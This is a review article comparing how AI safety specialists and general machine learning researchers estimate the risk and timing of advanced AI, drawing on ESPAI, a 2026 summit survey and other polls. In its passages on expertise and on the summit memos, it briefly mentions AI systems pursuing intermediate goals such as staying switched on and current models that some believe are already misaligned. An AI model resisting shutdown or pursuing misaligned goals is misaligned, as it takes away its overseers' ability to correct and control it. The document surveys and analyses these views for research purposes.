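# How AI Safety Specialists' Views Differ from Those of General Machine Learning Researchers

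## The two groups and three explanations of their disagreement

AI safety specialists tend to think advanced AI is more dangerous and closer than machine learning researchers in general do. Researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals answered a large survey in October 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5%. In February 2026, 59 leaders of the safety field answered a survey before an invitation-only summit, and their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%.

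Those two figures come from different questions. The 2023 question was about AI and had no deadline, which should raise its figure. The 2026 question had a deadline of 2100 but covered any cause, which should raise its figure too. A nuclear war would count, for example, and one respondent had that in mind. AI also progressed quickly in the more than two years between the surveys. Some of the fivefold gap may therefore have nothing to do with who was answering.

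### Who belongs to which group

A safety specialist is someone whose main work is reducing severe risks from AI. Some do technical research, for instance on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Others work on governance, meaning laws, standards and company policy. People who study present-day harms such as biased hiring software often call themselves AI ethicists instead, and surveys of safety specialists rarely include them. A conference author is a researcher surveyed because they had published a paper, on any topic, at a major machine learning venue.

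Conference authors are easy to identify from publication records, without anyone having to judge who is an expert. The main survey of them is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from a year of publications at six venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR). They found email addresses for 92% of the names and wrote to every address.

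No such list exists for safety specialists, so each surveyor defines the group differently. Some contact people who work on long-term questions at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The respondents to the February 2026 survey had been invited to a summit on existential risk. Other surveys ask respondents to classify themselves. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field asked 111 respondents what best described their current work, and 9.3%, or at most ten people, chose AI safety. Most of those had come through the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, whereas most of the people Field invited were NeurIPS authors. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety specialists, the interviewer approached only people who already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute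 (MIRI), a historically influential safety organisation that many of the interviewees criticised. The views attributed to safety specialists can thus depend quite a lot on how the surveyor recruited them.

The two groups also overlap. A specialist who published a safety paper at NeurIPS in 2022 belonged on ESPAI's 2023 mailing list. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that such people are probably more likely than others to respond, and that a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But she thinks they make up a small share of respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Nearly every safety specialist would presumably pick that answer, so 10.3% is a rough upper limit on their share, which could be much lower.

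General researchers also disagree among themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from universities and some from frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five prominent people cannot represent a field of many thousands, but the split is a reason not to treat everyone outside safety work as a single group.

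### How to read the numbers

Most risk questions combine extinction and disempowerment. Disempowerment means a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, which people could survive. The distinction matters to respondents. For example, one of the safety leaders in 2026 put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future a bad one. Popular discussion often uses "doom" for all of these outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the word can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, depending on who is using it.

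The size of the gap depends on whether medians or means are compared. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is 19.6%, mostly because of one person. Answers about AI risk are similarly lopsided. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2% on the ESPAI question that produced the conference authors' 5% median. The safety leaders' mean was 34%, about twice the conference authors' mean, while their median was five times as high. Mixing medians and means adds to the confusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports the conference authors' mean as 14.4% for "extinction" within 100 years, but that figure comes from another version of the ESPAI question, which also covered disempowerment.

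Questions about timing depend on the milestone. ESPAI uses two:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation.

HLMI and FAOL both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and both exclude jobs such as jury service where being human is the point. They sound nearly identical, but in 2016, 2022 and 2023 conference authors' forecasts for FAOL were more than sixty years later than those for HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. If the two terms describe the same event, the difference is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the way a question is worded or presented, with its subject unchanged. But the questions had different lead-ins (respondents had to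 estimate when several specific jobs would be automated before they were asked about FAOL), and some people may think of tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) differently.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. In Field's survey it meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. For the safety leaders in 2026 it meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A system could meet Field's definition and still be unable to cut hair or wire a house. The leaders' definition is less demanding than FAOL, which covers every occupation, so part of any difference between their dates and the conference authors' dates comes from the definitions.

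There is a further wrinkle in how surveys arrive at a single date. ESPAI respondents each give three pairs of a year and a probability. As Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains, the analysts then fit a continuous probability distribution to each person's answers and combine the distributions. Grace and colleagues combine them by averaging: if $F_i(t)$ is the probability that person $i$ gives to the milestone arriving by year $t$, the group's curve is

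$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

and the headline date is the year in which $\bar{F}(t)$ reaches 50%. For HLMI in the 2023 survey that year was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls 2047 a median estimate, which it is not in the ordinary sense of the middle person's answer. The safety leaders' headline date is a median in that sense: each named a year for a 50% chance of AGI, and the middle answer was 2033.

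In 2023, ESPAI received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. A low response rate skews the results only when the people who answer hold different views from those who do not, an error called non-response bias. The bias could run in either direction here. Safety specialists may be keener than most to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

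Self-selection is the broader problem of people entering a field, an event or a survey because of views they already hold, and its effects can be very large. In March 2026 Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put a close copy of the ESPAI question to the audience at a public talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who completed both the opening and closing surveys, the median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% band, around ten times the conference authors' figure. Only ten of the 89 rated their familiarity with the subject as expert level, and initial estimates did not differ noticeably between people who knew more about it and those who knew less. Kestin and Soares attributed the difference from ESPAI to self-selection, the different population, an added instruction to assume that AI companies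 proceed largely unimpeded, the use of answer bands, and the two-year interval. Their data cannot show how much each contributed.

### Expertise, self-selection and measurement

The comparison between safety specialists and conference authors has the same difficulty, and there are broadly three accounts of where the gap comes from.

The expertise explanation is that specialists worry more because they have learned things that other researchers had no reason to learn. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the concept were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism reflects unfamiliarity with the research more than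 disagreement with it. The evidence is fairly weak. The correlation was −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in answers. The sample also included safety researchers, who both know the term and worry about the risk, so the correlation partly restates the difference it is meant to explain. The safety researchers were also slightly less familiar than the others with standard machine learning concepts, and a conference author could fairly reply that their own estimate is low because they work with real systems.

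If expertise explains the gap, researchers who study the safety arguments for a reason unrelated to their prior opinion, such as an experimenter assigning the reading, should move towards the specialists' view. Specialists should also forecast better than other researchers on questions whose answers are now known. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* stresses that nobody has a track record on AGI itself. The forecasting test therefore has to rely on nearer events such as benchmark scores, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to predicting extinction.

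According to the self-selection explanation, safety researchers were worried about AI risk before they began working on it. Researchers who find the arguments for AI risk strong may move into safety, while those who find them weak stay in fields such as computer vision and are surveyed as conference authors. Enough of this sorting would make the two groups differ sharply even if doing safety research never changed anyone's mind. A well-known parallel is the philosophy of religion, where most specialists are theists although most philosophers are not. Sorting could also affect timelines, because someone who doesn't expect human-level AI until the next century has less reason to build a career around its dangers.

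Kestin and Soares suggest that career selection may also lower AI researchers' risk estimates, presumably because people who fear a technology are less likely to make a career of building it. If self-selection explains the disagreement, specialists should already have high estimates when they enter the field, and further years of safety work should raise them only slightly. Self-selection doesn't show which group is right, since a sound argument may be what led someone to take a safety job.

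According to the measurement explanation, much of the gap comes from differences in the surveys' wording, milestones, years and recruitment methods. It predicts that the gap will shrink when comparable samples answer the same question at the same time. Identical wording isn't enough, because people get onto a summit's guest list and a conference's author list in different ways. Panels that include several kinds of expert from the start come closer. For example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and others every month. Any gap that remains under comparable conditions needs another explanation.

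All three explanations can be true at once, even of one person. A graduate student might find an argument about AI risk convincing, leave for a safety job, and some years later answer a loosely worded question at a summit. Learning, sorting and measurement would all have affected that answer. Many survey results fit more than one explanation, so they cannot show how much each contributes. In the 2023 ESPAI, for example, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought about them little. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a topic presumably improves people's predictions, but that concern may also lead people to think about it. Separating the two requires evidence about which came first, which researchers could get by following the same people over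 time or by randomly assigning some people to study the subject.

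## Forecasts from surveys of conference authors

The 2023 round of ESPAI is the main evidence on what conference authors expect. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but people still generally use the 2023 figures. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer surveys, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still took its HLMI date from the 2023 round.

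Researchers' views may well have changed since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only 35% of ESPAI respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, though that question was about their hopes, not policy.

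### How the 2023 survey worked

The 2,778 respondents had all published in 2022 at one of the six venues. AI Impacts gave each person a random subset of the questions, which kept the survey short. It also often gave people different versions of a question, which made it possible to check whether the wording changed the answers. On timing, for example, half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. The other half saw three dates and estimated the probabilities. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight in the combined forecasts.

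Some questions therefore have only a few hundred answers, and readers have wrongly concluded that most people skipped the questions about extinction. AI Impacts replies that the survey had two types of question mentioning human extinction, and that 97% of respondents answered some version of one and 95% answered some version of the other. Because the versions were assigned at random, the 655 people who answered one version should resemble the other respondents, so their answers give a noisier estimate of what the whole group would have said.

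### When human-level AI becomes feasible

The 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question gave a combined forecast of a 10% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The FAOL question went to 774 people, whose combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

The 10% dates get less attention than the 50% dates, but they matter more to anyone deciding how urgently to prepare. In October 2023 these researchers collectively gave HLMI about a 10% chance of being feasible within roughly four years. Adamczewski argues against quoting a median year alone. He pools the answers about tasks and occupations and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That sounds much more cautious than "50% by 2047", partly because the pooled figure includes the later FAOL answers.

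AI Impacts also estimated timelines less directly, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they started working in it. Extending each person's rate of progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 years until human-level performance in that area. This is fairly close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far from the 93 years from the FAOL question. It only weakly supports the earlier date, though, because reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them. On the other hand, most respondents thought that progress had sped up during their careers, which a straight line ignores.

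Individual researchers disagreed widely about when HLMI would arrive. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about its timing, 44% chose "not much" and only 10% chose "a lot". Many of them may not have known how much their colleagues' forecasts varied.

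The survey also asked what would happen after HLMI, which matters for risk because AI that improves itself quickly would leave people less time to correct mistakes. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

### The chance of extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked almost all respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median was 10% for "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The means were 23% and 9%. About 38% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

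Each respondent also received one of three questions that mentioned extinction or disempowerment directly:

| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, with no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
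| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second row looks wrong at first because losing control of AI is only one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the groups' answers are inconsistent with each other.

The difference is also smaller than the medians suggest. Respondents favoured round numbers, and hardly anyone in the first group can have answered between 5% and 10%. The median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% once half of a group answers at least 10%. In the first group 47% did so, and in the second 51%, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median. When conference authors are compared with safety specialists, the authors' median of 5% could easily have been 10% with almost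 the same opinions, but reaching 25%, the safety leaders' median, would have taken a much larger shift.

The answers also do not show how much of the probability was for literal extinction, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Some respondents described other kinds of disaster in their comments, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers often worry more about those. Summaries that report a "5% chance of extinction" therefore probably overstate how likely respondents thought extinction was.

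Many respondents also held mixed views, which the averages don't show. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Overall, 64% of respondents put some probability on both extremes. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) found something similar in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that used different questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest group in that survey, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

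Respondents gave substantial risk estimates but were often unsympathetic to other people's fears. ESPAI asked 671 of them to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Someone can consistently think that most public worry about AI is confused and that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, perhaps for reasons the public hasn't heard of.

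Seniority made little difference. Overall, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 56.3% of those whose work had more than 10,000 citations. Time in the field mattered somewhat more: the share was 48.0% among people with at least twenty years' experience. These results are evidence against the simplest version of the expertise explanation, in which knowing more about AI makes people more worried. Knowledge of safety arguments in particular could still have that effect, since someone can work on computer vision for twenty years without reading those arguments.

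Other surveys of similar researchers give some idea of how stable the 5% figure is. Grace and colleagues compare it with a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors divided their probability among the same five outcomes. The median for the "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked 327 authors from computational linguistics conferences whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. The 2019 median is lower than ESPAI's, and the 2022 result is hard to convert into a probability, but both surveys found concern among more than a handful of people.

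### What changed between 2016 and 2023

The questions have stayed almost the same since 2016, so the rounds can show how opinion has changed. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at those two conferences held opinions very similar to those of the full sample, so the venues added in 2023 probably account for little of the change.

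| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of extremely good outcomes | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then thirteen years earlier between summer 2022 and October 2023. The release of ChatGPT in between probably contributed to the change. Forecasts for FAOL first moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Forecasts changed much less for narrower tasks that researchers expected sooner, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, researchers expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average change was only one year. Compared with 2016, they expected most of the repeated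 tasks later.

Between 2022 and 2023, conference authors came to expect HLMI much sooner, but as a group they did not become more pessimistic about it. The mean probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, with fewer than half of respondents giving 10% or more in each year. Shorter timelines might be expected to raise estimates of risk, since they leave less time to make AI safe. Different people answered in each year, so individuals who shortened their timelines may also have become more worried.

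### What researchers worry about without a prompt

A survey from University College London seems to give a very different picture of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 AI papers posted on arXiv, an online repository, between January 2020 and February 2024. They invited 99,516 randomly selected authors and analysed 4,260 responses received between 20 June and 22 July 2024. Respondents named 92 countries, most often the United States (25%). About 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

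This group is broader than ESPAI's conference authors. Papers on arXiv need not be peer reviewed, and the sample includes scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Still, 75% said that their job mostly involved AI. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. It also notes that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

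The London team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and received 3,718 answers. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team revised them. The team then sorted every answer by hand into up to three categories. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

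Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4% of answers, or about 126 people, including anyone who mentioned it alongside another worry. This figure depends on how the team defined its categories. The team counted "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk, but it had a separate category for alignment and control, meaning whether AI follows human values and stays under human control, which received 4.0%. Another 1.0% went to disempowerment, which included an answer about humans losing power as AI systems become more capable and general. Safety specialists would treat all three categories as closely related. Together they account for at most 8.4% of answers, or less if some answers were counted in more than one category.

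Karanam, who did most of the sorting, similarly writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. But even counting that group, more than nine in ten researchers worried mainly about something else.

Just over half of the London respondents (51%) agreed that AGI was inevitable, although the survey left them to decide what AGI meant. About 5% of those who agreed worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Scepticism about AGI therefore explains some of the lack of concern, but most researchers who expected AGI still named a different worry.

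### Why the two surveys seem to conflict

The London paper's 3% and ESPAI's 5% measure different things. The 3% is the share of respondents who thought of existential risk without being prompted, while the 5% is the median probability that respondents gave after the survey had raised the possibility of extinction.

Asking people for their single greatest worry reveals little about what else they take seriously. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and is certain that it is already flooding social media with false stories. Her extinction estimate would equal the median in ESPAI, but in the London survey she might well write "misinformation". If every researcher ranked extinction as their second greatest worry about AI, the London figure would be zero.

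Asking for a probability has the opposite weakness, because everyone gives a number, even people who have never considered the subject. ESPAI respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median of 5%. Their answers may be sincere, but they probably don't reflect firm opinions that affect what these people read, fund or work on.

ESPAI contains some evidence that its respondents, like London's, put familiar dangers ahead of runaway AI when they could compare several. In the survey, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven troubling scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and the manipulation of public opinion came second with 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern.

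Grace (2017), discussing the 2016 results in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, pointed out that someone who thinks disaster very likely might not support safety research because they consider the situation hopeless. In 2023, 54% of the respondents who read a summary of the argument that advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals called it a very important problem or one of the field's most important, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

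The samples may also account for some of the difference. London's broader group might have given a lower probability than ESPAI's if asked for one. But the same person could easily have given both answers, so the results don't require the two groups to differ.

Safety specialists have chosen to work on severe risks from AI, so presumably far more than 3% of them would name such a risk as their greatest worry. When asked for a probability, the two groups give medians that differ by a factor of perhaps five. They quite possibly differ by a larger factor in how often the subject comes to mind. This second difference may also be weaker evidence about who is right, because people's jobs affect what they think about every day. Researchers who work on biased training data will mention bias first.

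### Whether researchers' guesses are worth having

O'Donovan and colleagues think ESPAI's questions are badly conceived. They object that the survey treats respondents as having "privileged access to relevant knowledge" and asks them to predict the future, which they say reveals very little about how uncertain or divided researchers are. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Their argument draws on earlier work in the sociology of technology, which suggests that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed. If so, a precise-looking probability from an insider overstates the insider's confidence. Scientific American reported a related complaint, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence.

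AI Impacts accepts part of the criticism in its reply. It calls the forecasts "rough estimates" and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable, but it gives two reasons for collecting them anyway.

People used to say that nobody working in AI worried about existential risk. That could have reassured the public if it were true, but the survey shows it was false, even if the forecasts themselves are inaccurate. Grace made the same point to New Scientist, saying that a general belief that the risk is not tiny is "much more telling than the exact percentage risk". The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* repeats the remark.

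The second reason is that decisions about AI depend on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. A government that decides against regulating a technology is guessing that the harms will be small. AI Impacts thinks that, without trustworthy models, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

The first argument is stronger because it requires only sincere answers, whereas the second requires AI researchers to guess better than other people, which the London team doubts. Grace and colleagues mention research in which subject-matter experts forecast poorly, and the 69-year gap between their HLMI and FAOL dates is another reason for doubt. Averaging many poor guesses can produce a fairly good one if the errors are independent, but AI researchers' errors may not be, since the researchers read the same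 papers and are surprised by the same systems.

O'Donovan and colleagues are less convincing when they say that ESPAI obscures disagreement. Grace and colleagues published the spread of individual answers and featured it prominently in their conclusions. The criticism applies more to the many news stories that reduced those answers to a single percentage. O'Donovan and colleagues also go beyond their data when they infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Half of their respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, and the team did not ask how likely they thought it was to end in catastrophe.

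## Forecasts from surveys of safety specialists

Surveys of safety specialists cover a few dozen people each, far fewer than ESPAI. In the main recent one, from February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees about risk, timelines and priorities. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit, runs the summit for leading figures in the effort to reduce existential risks. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers.

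### The 2026 summit survey

| | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year with a 25% chance of AGI (48 answers) | 2030 | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

The risk estimates cover almost the whole scale, though even the lowest, 5%, equals the conference authors' median in 2023. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%. Nine people answered 70% or more, which pulls the mean well above the median.

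Some of the spread comes from respondents interpreting "disempowerment" differently, so two people who expect the same future could give quite different probabilities. One respondent would not call it disempowerment if present-day humans had died out, as long as humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. Another distinguished losing control from deliberately handing it to AI successors that share many human values. A third wondered how much control most people have over their own lives even now.

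For the timeline questions, AGI meant AI able to "fully automate the vast majority (>90%) of roles in the 2025 economy". As in ESPAI, the questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The definition includes manual work, and several respondents said this made their forecasts later. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, because they expected robots to be the limiting factor.

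Half of the respondents named a year between 2031 and 2036, so they appear to agree more on dates than on risk. But each person gave only the year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, which doesn't show how unsure they were. One person's uncertainty can be far wider than the spread of a group's medians. In January 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2195.

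Specialists who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of its risk, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25). It accounts for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates and, with 59 people, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Memos that attendees wrote for the summit suggest other sources of disagreement. Some argued that alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour seen in recent models. Others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable. Some attendees considered getting AI systems to do the alignment research a workable strategy, while others could not see how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

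Specialists may also misjudge one another's timelines. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024) reports that alignment researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly believed that their community did. In the February 2026 summit results, nearly four in five respondents gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, which also contradicts the stereotype that everyone in AI safety expects it almost immediately.

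### Disputes about the guest list

The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserved attention. A critic who commented on the published results said the organisers had invited people partly because those people shared a particular set of ideas, given them memos by prominent holders of those ideas, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic associated these ideas with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and with two shared workplaces, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

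*Summit on Existential Security 2023*, CEA's account of an earlier summit, explains that a committee of eight advisers chose some of the roughly 160 attendees, and that CEA asked about 25 people to recommend less well-known members of their networks. CEA also said that it was not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work. If the 2026 invitations were handled similarly, personal networks greatly influenced who answered, and some respondents may not have been leaders in any strong sense.

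One of the organisers replied that the selection was fair enough for an event about existential risk, and that the critic had exaggerated the influence of the memos. The organisers highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones were less popular than others. Many attendees had probably thought about the questions beforehand, and many had probably answered them before reading the memos, although the organiser did not have full data on this.

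The memos matter more for the questions about priorities than for the headline figures. According to the critic, several widely read memos argued for more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. Such a memo could easily affect where a reader wants money to go, but it has no obvious bearing on when they expect AGI.

Another commenter thought the organiser's reply missed the point, because several groups that care about existential risk don't belong to the cluster the critic described. The commenter listed the circle around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and the circle around the AI company Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about half of these groups were decently represented at the summit.

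It is hard to tell which way the guest list biased the median. Inviting more people from MIRI or the pause campaign would probably have raised it, and inviting more academics might have lowered it. The organisers also left out attendees who did not consent to publication, which they acknowledge as another source of bias.

### Two surveys from 2020 and 2021

Earlier surveys give some idea of how much specialists' median forecast depends on who runs the survey and how. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He directly contacted MIRI's researchers and people who had recently left OpenAI, and reached people at five other organisations through a colleague at each (Bensinger, 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*).

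For both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The first question was about this happening because humanity did not do enough technical safety research, and the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. The second was about it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

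Several respondents gave a much higher answer to the second question because they thought good research might exist and still fail to prevent a disaster. For example, the company building the AI might ignore the research, or competitors might reject a safer design because of its disadvantages. One person answered 20% and 90%, and explained that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient.

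Neither question was specifically about extinction. One respondent pointed out that a future could be far better than the present and still fall drastically short of what was possible. That respondent answered 20% to both questions as a compromise between counting such futures and counting only outright disasters, and would have answered lower for outright disasters alone.

Bensinger also published the anonymised individual answers, which give these medians by employer:

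| Affiliation | Respondents | Too little safety research | AI not doing what its deployers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Open Philanthropy, a funder of safety work | 4 | 17.5% | 42.5% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% | 26% |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 10 | 10% | 15% |
| None given | 16 | 20% | 35% |

The table leaves out two people from the Center for Human-Compatible AI or elsewhere at UC Berkeley, who answered 15% and 63% to the second question. It also leaves out a person who gave ranges instead of single numbers and answered 10% to 90% to that question.

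These groups are tiny, but MIRI's respondents clearly differ from the others. They do not account for the overall result, since the median for the second question among respondents who named another employer was 26%, not far below the 30% for all respondents.

Answers also varied with the type of work respondents had done. On the second question, the 26 people who had done a lot of technical safety research but not much governance or strategy work gave a median answer of 35%. The ten with the opposite background gave a median of 16.5%. Four of the technical researchers were from MIRI, and without them the technical median falls to 30%.

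Individual answers to the second question ranged from 2% to 98%. The person who answered 2% was a technical safety researcher at OpenAI who thought humanity had about a 94% chance of achieving AGI, so the low estimate did not come from doubting that AGI was possible. Bensinger had expected more agreement. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like his first question. Of the 19 respondents who best fit that description, 11 (58%) did so. He thought opinion in the field had probably shifted since 2017, but also that his original prediction may have been too confident.

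Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) had surveyed many of the same organisations nine months earlier, in August 2020. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, they wrote to 135 safety and governance researchers and received 75 responses. They published only a summary, which covered the kinds of catastrophe respondents had in mind. Scott Alexander described some of the other results in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was about 10% and the mean was 23%, with individual answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%.

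Respondents' median estimate of the risk over the next fifty years was about 5%. The median rose to about 25% when they were asked to assume that the communities most concerned about the risk did no further work. As a group, they seem to have thought that their own field was reducing the risk substantially.

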